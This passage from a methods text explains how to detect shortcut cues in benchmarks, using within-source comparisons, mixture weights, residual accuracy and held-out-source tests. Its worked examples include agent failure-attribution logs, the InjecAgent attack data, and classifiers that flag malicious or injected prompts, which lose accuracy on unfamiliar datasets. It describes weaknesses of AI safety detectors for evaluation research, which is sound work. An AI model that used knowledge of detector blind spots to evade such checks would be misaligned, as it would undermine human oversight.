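*DecisionPivot* does not treat the adjusted figure as the effect of training, because nobody knows what the control models were trained on. The same problem affects a search for shortcuts. If the control models also follow the cue, they show part of the gap too, and subtracting it removes some of the effect being studied.

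Even a control that ignores the cue gives only a rough correction. In the invented example, suppose q falls from 0.8 in source 1 to 0.7 in source 2. The cue-following model then scores 86% and 58%, a drop of 28 points, and the control scores 80% and 70%, a drop of 10. Subtraction leaves 18 points, although the cue accounts for 24. The correction is too large because the cue-following model works out only 40% of the items, so the extra difficulty lowers its score by only 4 points.

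### Comparing items within one source

A more direct method compares accuracy within one source, between items where the cue points to the right label and cue-conflicting items, where it points to the wrong one. If the model follows the cue on a share r of the items in each group and answers a share q of the rest correctly, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)·q on items where the cue is right. On cue-conflicting items, its accuracy is only (1 − r)·q, because following the cue always gives a wrong answer. The difference between the two accuracies is r.

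| | Source 1 (cue right on 90%) | Source 2 (cue right on 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the cue: all items | 86% | 62% |
| – where the cue is right | 92% | 92% |
| – where the cue is wrong | 32% | 32% |
| Model that ignores the cue: all items | 86% | 62% |
| – where the cue is right | 86% | 62% |
| – where the cue is wrong | 86% | 62% |

The difference is 60 points, or r, in both sources for the model that follows the cue, and zero for the model that ignores it, however hard the second source is. The calculation also works for a model that tries each question first and uses the cue only when it gets stuck. If it uses the cue on 20% of the items, the difference is 20 points, which is the share of answers that the cue decides.

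This assumes that the two kinds of item are equally hard for a model that ignores the cue. If such a model's accuracy is a on the items where the cue is right and c on the cue-conflicting ones, the difference becomes r + (1 − r)·(a − c). A model with r = 0 would appear to follow the cue on 15% of items if its accuracy were 15 points lower on the cue-conflicting ones. The gap between Easy and Hard items that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI gives a cue reliance of 21% if a = c, and less if the Hard pairs are harder even for a model that ignores the cue.

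The result can depend on which items are compared. Balepur and colleagues found that models did much better on multiple-choice items they could answer from the options alone than on others, which looks like heavy reliance on cues in the options. The advantage disappeared when they used a stricter filter that does not flag items whose question is easy to guess. The first split had probably mixed easy items with cue-dependent ones.

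A good score on cue-conflicting items means little by itself. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) describes a test of whether models can recognise positive and negative emotion in video clips. The test contains 620 clips from seven sources in which the words suggest the opposite of the correct answer, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Every multimodal language model not trained for the task scored far below chance. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a merely low score, because difficulty can reduce a model to guessing, but a model does worse than guessing only if something misleads it.

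Yet a program that reverses a text-only model's answers gets 94.4% of these clips right without using the picture or sound. *Words Speak Louder?* therefore interprets this result alongside another 280 clips, in which a striking gesture or facial expression is misleading instead. Most of a panel of four text-only models could identify the correct label from the words of those clips, so reversing a text-only model's answers would usually fail there. The same panel helped select the 620 clips, since a clip stayed in only if most of the four models misread its words. The scores measure how models perform when the words are thoroughly misleading, but not how often ordinary clips contain such words.

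### Two methods that tie on AFTraj

Xu and Gao's audit of the AFTraj benchmark is a good example of the whole procedure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, built AFTraj from about 2,300 logs of AI agents working on coding, mathematics and open-ended "agentic" tasks. The logs include successful runs and failures from two sources, each labelled in a different way.

To make an injected failure, Zhang and colleagues took a successful run, had a language model rewrite one turn to contain an error, and let the agents continue from there. They discarded the run if the agents still succeeded. The researchers did not have to judge where the error was, because they had chosen its position. A natural failure is a run that went wrong without interference. For these, the researchers used several language model calls to propose the turn where the decisive error occurred, and further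 calls to check each proposal. A proposal became the label only if a majority of the checks confirmed that the error was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest of its kind.

The official test contains 108 injected and 55 natural failures. A method reads each log one turn at a time and raises an alarm when it detects an error. It scores only if its first alarm is on the labelled turn. Xu and Gao ran several language models, including GPT-4.1, without training them for the task. They also trained a word classifier, a restricted-input predictor that uses only the words of the current turn and so cannot check them against earlier turns.

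| Method | Injected (108) | Natural (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 71 (65.7%) | 11 (20.0%) | 82 (50.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 (48.1%) | 30 (54.5%) | 82 (50.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 (63.9%) | 30 (54.5%) | 99 (60.7%) |
| Probe | 84 (77.8%) | 17 (30.9%) | 101 (62.0%) |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each find 82 of the 163 errors, but the classifier leads by 17.6 points on injected failures (95% interval 4.0 to 31.5) and GPT-4.1 leads by 34.5 points on natural ones (15.4 to 52.0). Someone who saw only the totals in the last column might conclude that GPT-4.1 was no better at finding errors than a program that counts words.

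The word classifier depends wholly on the wording of one turn, so by the earlier formula its accuracy measures how reliable that cue is. Its accuracy is 65.7% on injected failures and 20.0% on natural ones. If GPT-4.1 depended on the same cue, and both sources were equally hard, its accuracy should also fall from injected to natural failures. It rises by 6.4 points, although the interval is wide enough to include a fall. Probe is a linear classifier that Xu and Gao trained on the internal activations of a language model, Qwen3-8B, as it reads the log up to the current turn. Probe's accuracy falls by 46.9 points, close to the word classifier's fall of 45.7. Although Probe can in principle use the earlier turns, its errors are distributed between the two sources much like those of the word classifier, which uses only one turn.

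A tie of this kind depends on the mixture. If injected failures have weight w and natural ones 1 − w, the two methods are equal when

65.7w + 20.0(1 − w) = 48.1w + 54.5(1 − w).

Collecting terms gives 17.6w = 34.5(1 − w), so w = 34.5 / (17.6 + 34.5), or 66.3% with unrounded figures. Because the two methods tie on the test, this equals the test's actual share of injected failures, 108 out of 163. With the same predictions but equal numbers of each kind of failure, GPT-4.1 would lead 51.3% to 42.9%. With the same predictions and 80% injected failures, the word classifier would lead 56.6% to 49.4%.

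If one method leads by d₁ in source 1 and another leads by d₂ in source 2, they tie overall when source 1 has weight d₂ / (d₁ + d₂). For Probe and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two best methods in Xu and Gao's comparison, that weight is 63.0%. Source 1's weight in the test is just above this, so Probe comes first. With equal weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by 4.9 points. The interval for the crossing weight runs from 38.1% to 92.0%, so the data are insufficient to determine which of the two is ahead at the test's own mixture.

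A better mixture would have to be based on the purpose of the test, since the 66.3% figure only reflects how Zhang and colleagues assembled their data. A developer debugging agents in everyday use will encounter natural failures, and on those GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are equally good and far better than the two trained classifiers.

### Gains, losses and residual accuracy

The equal totals also conceal how little the word classifier and GPT-4.1 have in common:

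| | GPT-4.1 right | GPT-4.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier right | 36 | 46 |
| Word classifier wrong | 46 | 35 |

GPT-4.1 finds 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier misses, so its residual accuracy (its accuracy on items that a restricted-input predictor gets wrong) is 56.8%. It finds only 36 of the 82 failures that the classifier catches, or 43.9%. A model that relied on the same wording as the classifier should do better on the failures the classifier catches, so these results show no sign that GPT-4.1 uses the cue. The classifier succeeds mostly on injected failures, where GPT-4.1 is weaker anyway, but that explains less than three of the 13 points between the two figures. The rest of the gap amounts to about four failures, few enough to be due to chance.

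Call the items that only the language model gets right gains, and those that only the predictor gets right losses. Items that both get right count equally towards both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

model's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = (gains − losses) / number of items.

On AFTraj, there are 46 gains and 46 losses, so the difference is zero. Residual accuracy uses only the gains, so it can make a model with many losses look better than it is. Xu and Gao found such a case in Who&When Pro, which also contains the ALFAgent logs. The benchmark includes logs from DeepVideoDiscovery (DVD) and EVA, two agents that answer questions about videos. Errors tend to fall near the end of these logs, so a predictor that always picks the final step as the error does well.

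| Logs | Restricted-input predictor | Gains of GPT-4.1 | Losses | Accuracy gap (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj (163) | Words of one turn | 46 | 46 | 0.0 | 56.8% |
| DVD (168) | Final step | 27 | 39 | −7.1 | 60.0% |
| EVA (748) | Final step | 2 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.6% |
| Aegis (600) | Blame every agent | 124 | 9 | +19.2 | 21.0% |

On the DVD logs, GPT-4.1 finds 27 of the 45 errors that the final-step rule misses, a residual accuracy of 60.0%. But it also misses 39 errors that the rule finds, so it scores 7.1 points lower overall, even though the rule ignores the logs' content. On Aegis, where the rule is to blame every agent, GPT-4.1's residual accuracy is only 21.0%, but it misses almost nothing that the rule gets right and scores well above it overall. Ranking the sources by residual accuracy would put DVD first and Aegis third, although GPT-4.1 trails the rule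 on DVD and clearly beats it on Aegis.

The two sets of video logs also show why the wrong answers are worth keeping. On DVD, GPT-4.1 blamed the final step 84 times and was right every time, so its 57 errors on those logs must have a different cause from the rule's errors. On EVA, it blamed the final step in 744 of 748 logs. It was right on 399 of the 400 errors at the final step but on only 2 of the 348 at the step before. In the simple model, this 99-point difference in accuracy means that GPT-4.1 behaves like the final-step rule almost all the time. It may use position as a cue, or it may have some other reason for finding the last action suspicious, and the scores cannot show which. The average over both sets, 59.8% for GPT-4.1 and 63.3% for the rule, does not reveal the contrast between DVD and EVA.

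Residual accuracy also depends on the choice of predictor. On AFTraj, Probe finds 101 of the 163 errors and DeepSeek V4 Pro finds 99. Always naming the fourth turn, an even cruder rule than the word classifier, finds 42. On the other 121 errors, Probe and DeepSeek V4 Pro find 70 each, so Probe's lead comes entirely from errors that the fixed guess also finds.

Items that a weak predictor gets wrong may still contain cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which divides test items by whether one simple classifier gets them right, points out that a stronger classifier might find cues in the items its own classifier missed. A model could use those cues to get a high residual accuracy. But a predictor that is too strong may leave no items on which to calculate residual accuracy, as happened in the ALFAgent logs, where the step classifier missed nothing.

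### Is the source responsible?

The word classifier's collapse on natural failures looks like the mark of a cue that the injection process left behind. Xu and Gao warn that the official test cannot establish this, because the two kinds of failure come from different types of task. Every coding failure is injected, while most of the agentic failures are natural. The classifier might simply be good at coding logs. Their published figures are detailed enough to separate the two factors, with the mathematics rows following by subtraction:

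| Task and source | Failures | Word classifier right | GPT-4.1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, injected | 37 | 24 (65%) | 14 (38%) |
| Mathematics, injected | 49 | 39 (80%) | 29 (59%) |
| Mathematics, natural | 9 | 0 (0%) | 5 (56%) |
| Agentic, injected | 22 | 8 (36%) | 9 (41%) |
| Agentic, natural | 46 | 11 (24%) | 25 (54%) |

The results depend on the type of task. The classifier finds only 36% of the injected errors in agentic logs, compared with 73% in coding and mathematics together. Its lead over GPT-4.1 on injected failures comes entirely from coding and mathematics. Within the agentic logs, its gap between injected and natural failures shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5 (interval −11.6 to 36.8), and Probe's shrinks from 46.9 points to 8.5. The intervals for both smaller gaps include zero.

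The mathematics results point the other way: the classifier finds four fifths of the injected errors and none of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 does about equally well on both. There are only nine natural failures, but if the classifier's 19 misses had fallen at random among the 58 failures, the chance of their including all nine would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Type of task cannot explain this difference, since both kinds of error come from mathematics.

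Something other than a trace of the injection could still explain the difference. The classifier's training data contained 421 injected failures and only 217 natural ones, so it had more opportunity to learn what injected errors look like. GPT-4.1 had no training on either. The labels also differ, because language models located the natural errors. GPT-4.1 may agree with them even where a careful person would not, which could raise its score on natural failures. The scoring rule also complicates the comparison, because a classifier that gives the true error its highest score still fails if an earlier turn sets off the alarm.

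Xu and Gao ran a second experiment that removes several of these differences. They took all the agentic failures in AFTraj whose error occurs in the first 24 turns, 148 injected and 320 natural, and trained and tested two classifiers separately on each kind. Each classifier chose the turn with the highest score. One used the words of a turn, and the other used only its structure, meaning the speaker's role, the position and length of the turn, the length of the log, and whether the turn contained the markers "thought:" and "action:".

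| Predictor | Injected (148) | Natural (320) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the turn | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Structure of the turn | 44.6% | 63.1% |
| Always the same turn | 40.5% | 34.4% |

Classifiers that use a log's words outperform those that use its structure by almost 20 points on injected failures, but have no advantage on natural failures. Neither the type of task nor mixed training data can explain this difference, because all the logs are agentic and each classifier was trained on one source at a time. The wording of an injected error seems to carry information that the wording of a natural error lacks. As with ALFAgent, it is unclear whether that information is a trace of the language model that wrote the error or a plain statement of the mistake.

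The same figures are also evidence against treating natural failures as a clean standard of comparison. Structure alone picks out 63.1% of them, nearly twice as many as a fixed guess. Agents may in fact make their decisive errors at particular kinds of turn, or the language models that supplied the labels may tend to label such turns as decisive. Either way, a method could do well on natural failures without understanding them. In this experiment, the word classifier scores only six points lower on natural failures than on injected ones, compared with a 46-point gap in the official test. Those scores are not directly comparable, because the rules for choosing a turn differ, but most of the original gap evidently came from the particular conditions of the official test.

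### When pooling hides a solved source

In AFTraj, an average over two sources hid opposite results. CatchBench shows that an average can also hid​e a source that a trivial rule solves completely. Its configurations list each agent's capabilities in order, and Zhao and colleagues tried a rule that keeps the first capability and flags the rest as excess, without using their names or the task description.

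The rule found all 510 excess capabilities in the 340 configurations taken from InjecAgent, a test of attacks on AI agents, with no false alarms. The program that built this source always listed the user's tool first and the attacker's tools after it. The rule was perfect on no other source and did badly on some, with an F1 of 0.446 on agents built with the CrewAI framework and 0.106 on workflow templates from n8n, an automation platform. The contrast shows that the fault lies in how the InjecAgent data was built, since a rule that could really identify excess capabilities would have worked on other sources too.

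The position rule's pooled F1 would have given no warning, because it is similar to the scores of other methods. The rule keeps one capability in each of the 1,187 configurations, so it flags 5,547 of the 6,734 capabilities, while 2,893 are actually excess. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of those last two figures. The results above include 629 correct flags: 510 from InjecAgent, 99 from CrewAI and 20 from n8n. In the remaining three sources, the rule can miss at most one excess capability per configuration, so it makes between 1,913 and 2,193 correct flags there. Its pooled F1 must therefore lie between 0.60 and 0.67. Flagging everything gives 0.60, a scanner that combines five hand-written rules gives 0.65, and a language model gives 0.70.

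Pooling dilutes the perfect score because it counts capabilities instead of configurations. InjecAgent provides 29% of the configurations but only 13% of the capabilities. Servers that offer tools to agents have much longer lists, so they provide 45% of the capabilities from only 12% of the configurations. A pooled score therefore depends mainly on how a method handles those servers.

Looking at each source separately would not have been enough either if nobody had tried the position rule. The language model scored 0.990 on InjecAgent, which would have looked like excellent judgement without the rule's score of 1.000 for comparison. The model may have judged well, but its InjecAgent score is not evidence of that, because a blind rule can solve the same source.

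Zhao and colleagues checked the other sources in the same way. On the synthetic configurations, simple surface features are enough to separate the excess capabilities from the rest. On the fifth source, logs from a coding agent, no method beat the rule that flags everything, and the result on the servers depended on the one with 622 capabilities. CrewAI and n8n were the only sources where the best method had a lead that no such quirk explained. The models that made the labels also agreed least on these two sources. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.492 and 0.515, against 0.674 for the servers. Shuffling each list, as Zhao and colleagues did when they built the synthetic source, would easily remove the order cue in InjecAgent.

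## Holding out a whole source

In the official AFTraj test, the word classifier had learned from injected and natural failures together, and Xu and Gao separated the two sources only when they counted its errors. Researchers who train a classifier can instead leave one source out of the training data and test it on that source. This held-out-source test shows how much of a score depends on training items from the same source.

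### How the test works

Suppose the items come from K sources, S₁ to S_K, with nᵢ items in source Sᵢ. For each source Sᵢ in turn, the researchers

1. train a classifier on the other K − 1 sources,
2. test it on Sᵢ, which gives the held-out accuracy Hᵢ, and
3. subtract Hᵢ from Cᵢ, the accuracy on Sᵢ in ordinary cross-validation.

Cross-validation divides the items at random, so the training parts nearly always contain items from the same sources as the test part. The gap Cᵢ − Hᵢ measures what the classifier loses when it has seen nothing from Sᵢ. After K rounds every item has a held-out prediction, and the pooled held-out accuracy is

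H = (n₁H₁ + … + n_K H_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K).

In the chemistry example, the full pool has 5,000 answers, 1,000 from the workbook and 4,000 from the language model. A program that can learn only from the phrase "it is important to note" scores 82% in cross-validation. If it trains only on the model-written answers, it learns that the phrase marks a faulty answer, but the phrase never appears in the workbook, so it scores 50% there. If it trains only on the workbook, it learns nothing about the phrase and scores 50% on the model-written answers. The pooled gap between cross-validation and held-out accuracy is 32 points.

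Comparing errors between sources would also have exposed this program, but it can miss a classifier that uses a different cue in each source. Suppose faulty workbook answers usually lack a final full stop. A flexible classifier trained on both sources could learn both cues and reach 90% accuracy on each source, so the comparison would show no difference. If the workbook were held out of training, the same classifier would learn only the phrase, and its accuracy on the workbook would fall to 50%.

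The test requires retraining the model without one source. Researchers can rarely do this with a large language model, so they usually test a smaller model, or a classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Leaving out a large source also shrinks the training set, which can lower accuracy by itself. Comparing the result with a random split of the same size removes that effect.

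### Eighteen datasets of prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the test to classifiers that label prompts to a language model as malicious or benign. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin recorded the language model's activations at the end of each user message and trained a logistic regression on them.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier using activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources. When whole datasets were held out, its AUC was 0.912, which means it put 88 in 1,000 malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4 in cross-validation.

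| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | Held-out AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gaps are as published, although the AUCs given for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. The true gaps may be somewhat larger, for two reasons. Fomin chose which layer of each model to read partly by its held-out accuracy, which favours the held-out figures. Also, 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, were exact duplicates across datasets, so the classifier had already seen some of the "held-out" items in training.

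*False Sense of Security* (2025) found the same pattern in similar classifiers. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar datasets and fell by 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar ones. These are accuracies on single datasets, so they are not comparable with Fomin's pooled AUCs.

### What the pooled figure leaves out

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison source by source. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B:

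| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different prompts in the same dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so the two smallest gaps could easily be due to chance. The other gaps are too large for that. On Jayavibhav, the classifier lost more than half of its accuracy advantage over a baseline that always gives the same answer.

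Across all the datasets, held-out accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. The kind of prompt does not explain this spread. The classifier caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, though both datasets consist of direct harmful requests. The results also do not carry over from one language model to another. On InjecAgent, the classifier caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

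A pooled figure can understate the problem because it includes sources that are easy under either procedure. Several of the benign datasets were close to 100% in both. But a pooled AUC can also overstate the problem, because each source's scores come from a different classifier and may run higher in one source than in another. Suppose the malicious prompts in source 1 all score 0.4 and the benign ones 0.1, while in source 2 they score 0.9 and 0.6. The AUC is 1 within each source. But in the pooled data, the malicious prompts from source 1 rank below the benign prompts from source 2, so the AUC is 0.75 if all four groups are equally large.

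Something like this probably accounts for part of Fomin's gap, since the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 in some datasets to 0.73 in another. It cannot account for the whole gap, because the held-out AUC still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 when measured within each of the six datasets that contain both labels, where differences in level between sources do not matter.

The other datasets each contain only one label, so they have no AUC of their own. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) therefore rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign ones. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on average in the five datasets with a substantial share of both labels, so single-label sources are not the only cause of the gap.

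The result also depends on what counts as a source. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the similar HarmBench stayed in the training data, and vice versa. Holding out both at once lowered accuracy on the pair from 71.1% to 44.6%. If several datasets were built the same way, holding out only one of them is a lenient test.

### Which features depend on a single source?

A gap does not reveal which features of the prompts are responsible. To look for them, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic or style. A linear classifier trained on them gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when the classifier trains without source i. The retention score is

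rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all sources i.

Suppose there are four sources and a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier trains on all of them. Leaving out one source at a time changes the weight to 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 and 0.3. Dividing these by the original weight gives ratios of 0.95, 1.10, 0.90 and 0.15, and the retention score is the lowest, 0.15. Nearly all of the feature's weight depended on the fourth source. If the last weight had been 1.7, the score would have been 0.85. A negative ratio means that leaving out the source turned the feature from evidence of malice into evidence against it, or the reverse.

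Fomin flagged features with a score below 0.5 as dependent on a dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights, or 28%, fell below that threshold. The share is 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with a threshold of 0.7, a fourfold difference, and no threshold is obviously right. The share also rises when more features are included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. With Gemma-3-27B, the share of the top 50 was 44%.

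A feature can get a low score without being a surface cue. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that correctly detects that kind will lose its weight when that dataset is held out. Weight can also shift from one round to the next between features that often occur together.

The score does find features that simple counting would miss. Six of the 14 flagged features were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in benign ones, which makes them look informative. But this number is no more stable than the others. It would be 11 with a cut-off of 1.0 and one with a cut-off of 2.0.

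If the flagged features caused the gap, deleting them should bring the held-out score closer to the cross-validation score, but when Fomin deleted them all, the mean held-out AUC on the datasets with both labels barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. With Gemma-3-27B, deleting 22 flagged features raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for their loss. The remaining features may carry the same information about the source, in which case the classifier still relies on it. They may also carry legitimate evidence, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

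### Removing what identifies the source

Fomin next tested how accurately a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time with the autoencoder's features and 89.1% with the raw activations. Guessing at random among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest would be right about 14% of the time. As with BERT, which could identify the writers of CommonsenseQA questions, the classifier therefore had plenty of information about the source, but this does not show that the classifier for malicious prompts uses that information.

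The projection experiment tests this more directly. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B form a vector h of 4,096 numbers. From the dataset classifier, Fomin obtained the 16 directions u₁ to u₁₆ that best distinguish the datasets, then removed them from every vector:

h′ = h − [(u₁ · h)u₁ + … + (u₁₆ · h)u₁₆].

Here uₖ · h is the amount of direction uₖ in h, so h′ contains none of the 16. Fomin then repeated the held-out-source test with h′ in place of h. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if these directions had only misled the classifier. Removing 16 random directions, which Fomin did ten times, changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average.

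The average change was small, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The 16 directions held 9.2% of the original classifier's weight, compared with the 0.4% that 16 random directions would hold. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and malice partly overlap, but does not regard this as proven. The 16 directions may not contain all the information about the source, so the experiment does not show how well a classifier would perform without that information. Six other attempts to close the gap, including reweighting the datasets and training against a source detector, changed held-out accuracy by at most about one point.

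### Holding out the people who wrote the items

Long before these studies, Geva and colleagues had treated individual writers as sources. Besides testing whether BERT could recognise a writer, they tested it on questions by people whose work it had not seen in training. They did this for each of the five most productive writers and for five groups of five people who had written little. Each result was compared against a random split of the same size:

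| Dataset | Productive writers, one at a time | Groups of five less productive writers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Only the groups in OpenBookQA show a consistent loss. They are small, with roughly 45 to 130 questions each, and the results varied by several points between repetitions, but all five groups show a loss. In the other datasets, questions from unfamiliar writers were sometimes easier than a random sample.

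These differences may reflect a new writer's unfamiliar habits, the difficulty of the writer's questions, or both. To separate these causes, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a productive writer's questions from the test set into the training set, and removed other training items to keep its size the same. If the questions were just hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. In MNLI it barely changed, which suggests that the differences there came from difficulty.

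The rise shows that exposure to a writer helps, but not why. The model may have picked up the writer's style or learned about the writer's usual subjects.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a similar control for a model that does badly on a new dataset. Researchers train the model further on a small part of the new dataset, then test it again on both datasets. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the new data, the weakness probably lies in the model. If it gets worse on the original data, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their class priors differ or only one contains a certain surface cue.

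### Testing two corpora in both directions

With only two sources, holding out a source becomes a two-way transfer test: researchers train on each corpus and test on the other. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) did this for Urdu fake news, English fake news and English sarcasm, always training and testing in the same language. The model was XLM-RoBERTa, trained on text in 100 languages.

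| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained on the tested corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 50.1% | 95.3% |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% | 92.9% |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT (English news) | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| ISOT | WELFake | 50.1% | 98.8% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval (tweets) | 64.0% | 68.5% |

The Urdu corpora give the clearest result. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and genuine ones 35, while both kinds average 160 to 170 words in Notri-Fact. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind called 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles fake, although half of them are genuine. A model that had learned to label long articles as fake would produce this result.

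Haroon reports the result as a macro F1 of 0.005, but that is the F1 for genuine articles alone. The average over both classes is about 0.34, which is expected when a model gives nearly every article the same label.

The reverse test supports the length explanation. A model trained on Notri-Fact, where length is almost useless, reached 77.3% on Ax-to-Grind. The two corpora must therefore share some usable evidence, so the complete failure of the model trained on Ax-to-Grind must have a cause specific to that training. Length is the obvious candidate, though any other cue that makes all of Notri-Fact look like the fake half of Ax-to-Grind would have the same effect.

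To check whether the model relied on length, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and repeated the training and testing within that corpus. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. Length could still be a cue, though. The average genuine article is shorter than 50 words, so many fake articles would still be longer than the genuine ones after the cut. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and see whether the original model starts to classify them as genuine.

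The other pairs are harder to interpret. Transfer between the English news corpora failed in both directions, and the model trained on ISOT scored below 55% on WELFake, which is what labelling every article fake would score. All of ISOT's genuine articles come from Reuters, so the model may have learned to recognise Reuters, but the corpora also differ in other ways that could explain the failure. For sarcasm, Haroon describes the transfer from tweets to forum posts as a collapse in one place and as unfinished in another, so only the result for transfer from forum posts to tweets is usable.

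That direction shows why the last column of the table matters. The model trained on forum posts has an F1 of 0.788 on forum posts and 0.642 on tweets, so Haroon measures a drop of 14.6 points. But sarcasm is harder to detect in tweets, and even a model trained on tweets reaches only 0.688 on them. Compared with that model, the loss is 4.6 points.

### When the subject matter changes too

A new source usually brings new topics and vocabulary, and often different class priors and labelling standards. Any of these can lower accuracy even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. Training a second model on the held-out source, as in the sarcasm comparison, accounts for how difficult its items are. But it doesn't show whether the first model lacked knowledge of the subject or relied on a cue that doesn't work in the new source.

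One can estimate the effect of topic by changing it and keeping as much else as possible the same. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector of machine-written text on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested it on the tenth. The same language models produced the machine-written text in every domain. Across the held-out domains, the AUC ranged from 0.825 to 0.987 and averaged 0.934, compared with 0.982 on the ordinary test set. The loss could be far greater when the whole benchmark changed. A detector trained on peer reviews scored 1.000 on other peer reviews and 0.533 on MAGE.

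Changing the topic thus lowers the score by about five points here. Some of that drop may come from surface cues, because each MAGE domain is a dataset with its own format.

The reverse control keeps the subject matter the same and changes only how labels correlate with sources. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with two collections of clinical notes and one of online posts, each drawn from two sources. In training, 20% of the items from one source and 80% from the other were positive. Every test set drew equally from the same two sources and was half positive overall, but the positive shares within the sources varied from about 9% and 91% to about 91% and 9%.

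Accuracy in the worst-performing group of items fell almost linearly as the mixture moved away from the one in training, with a straight line accounting for 86% to 97% of the variation. New topics cannot explain this, since there were none. When Tan and colleagues discarded training items until label and source were unrelated, accuracy on the reversed mixture rose from 57% to 65% on average, despite the smaller training set. The control works only if every source contains both labels.

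A drop in performance may also come from the decision threshold. A classifier can still rank items correctly in a new source but call too many or too few of them positive. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) held out each of five facial expression datasets in turn. Over the 12 muscle movements they studied, F1 fell by 0.19 on average and AUC by only 0.03. One reason is that how often the movements occur varies greatly between datasets. The upper lip is raised, for example, in 65% of the images in one dataset and 1% in another.

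AUC has the opposite weakness. It can hide failures that matter in use. In the MAGE test, AUC fell five points, while the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 80% to 59%. Reporting both kinds of measure makes it easier to tell a loss of ranking ability from a misplaced threshold.

Small gaps also need to be checked against chance variation. When Hinduja and colleagues repeated ordinary cross-validation on a single dataset, dividing the people at random each time, F1 for a typical muscle movement had a 95% margin of ±0.065. A held-out gap of a few hundredths could therefore come from the division alone. To check their own gaps, they resampled the people in each dataset 1,000 times, a method similar to Xu and Gao's bootstrap over groups.

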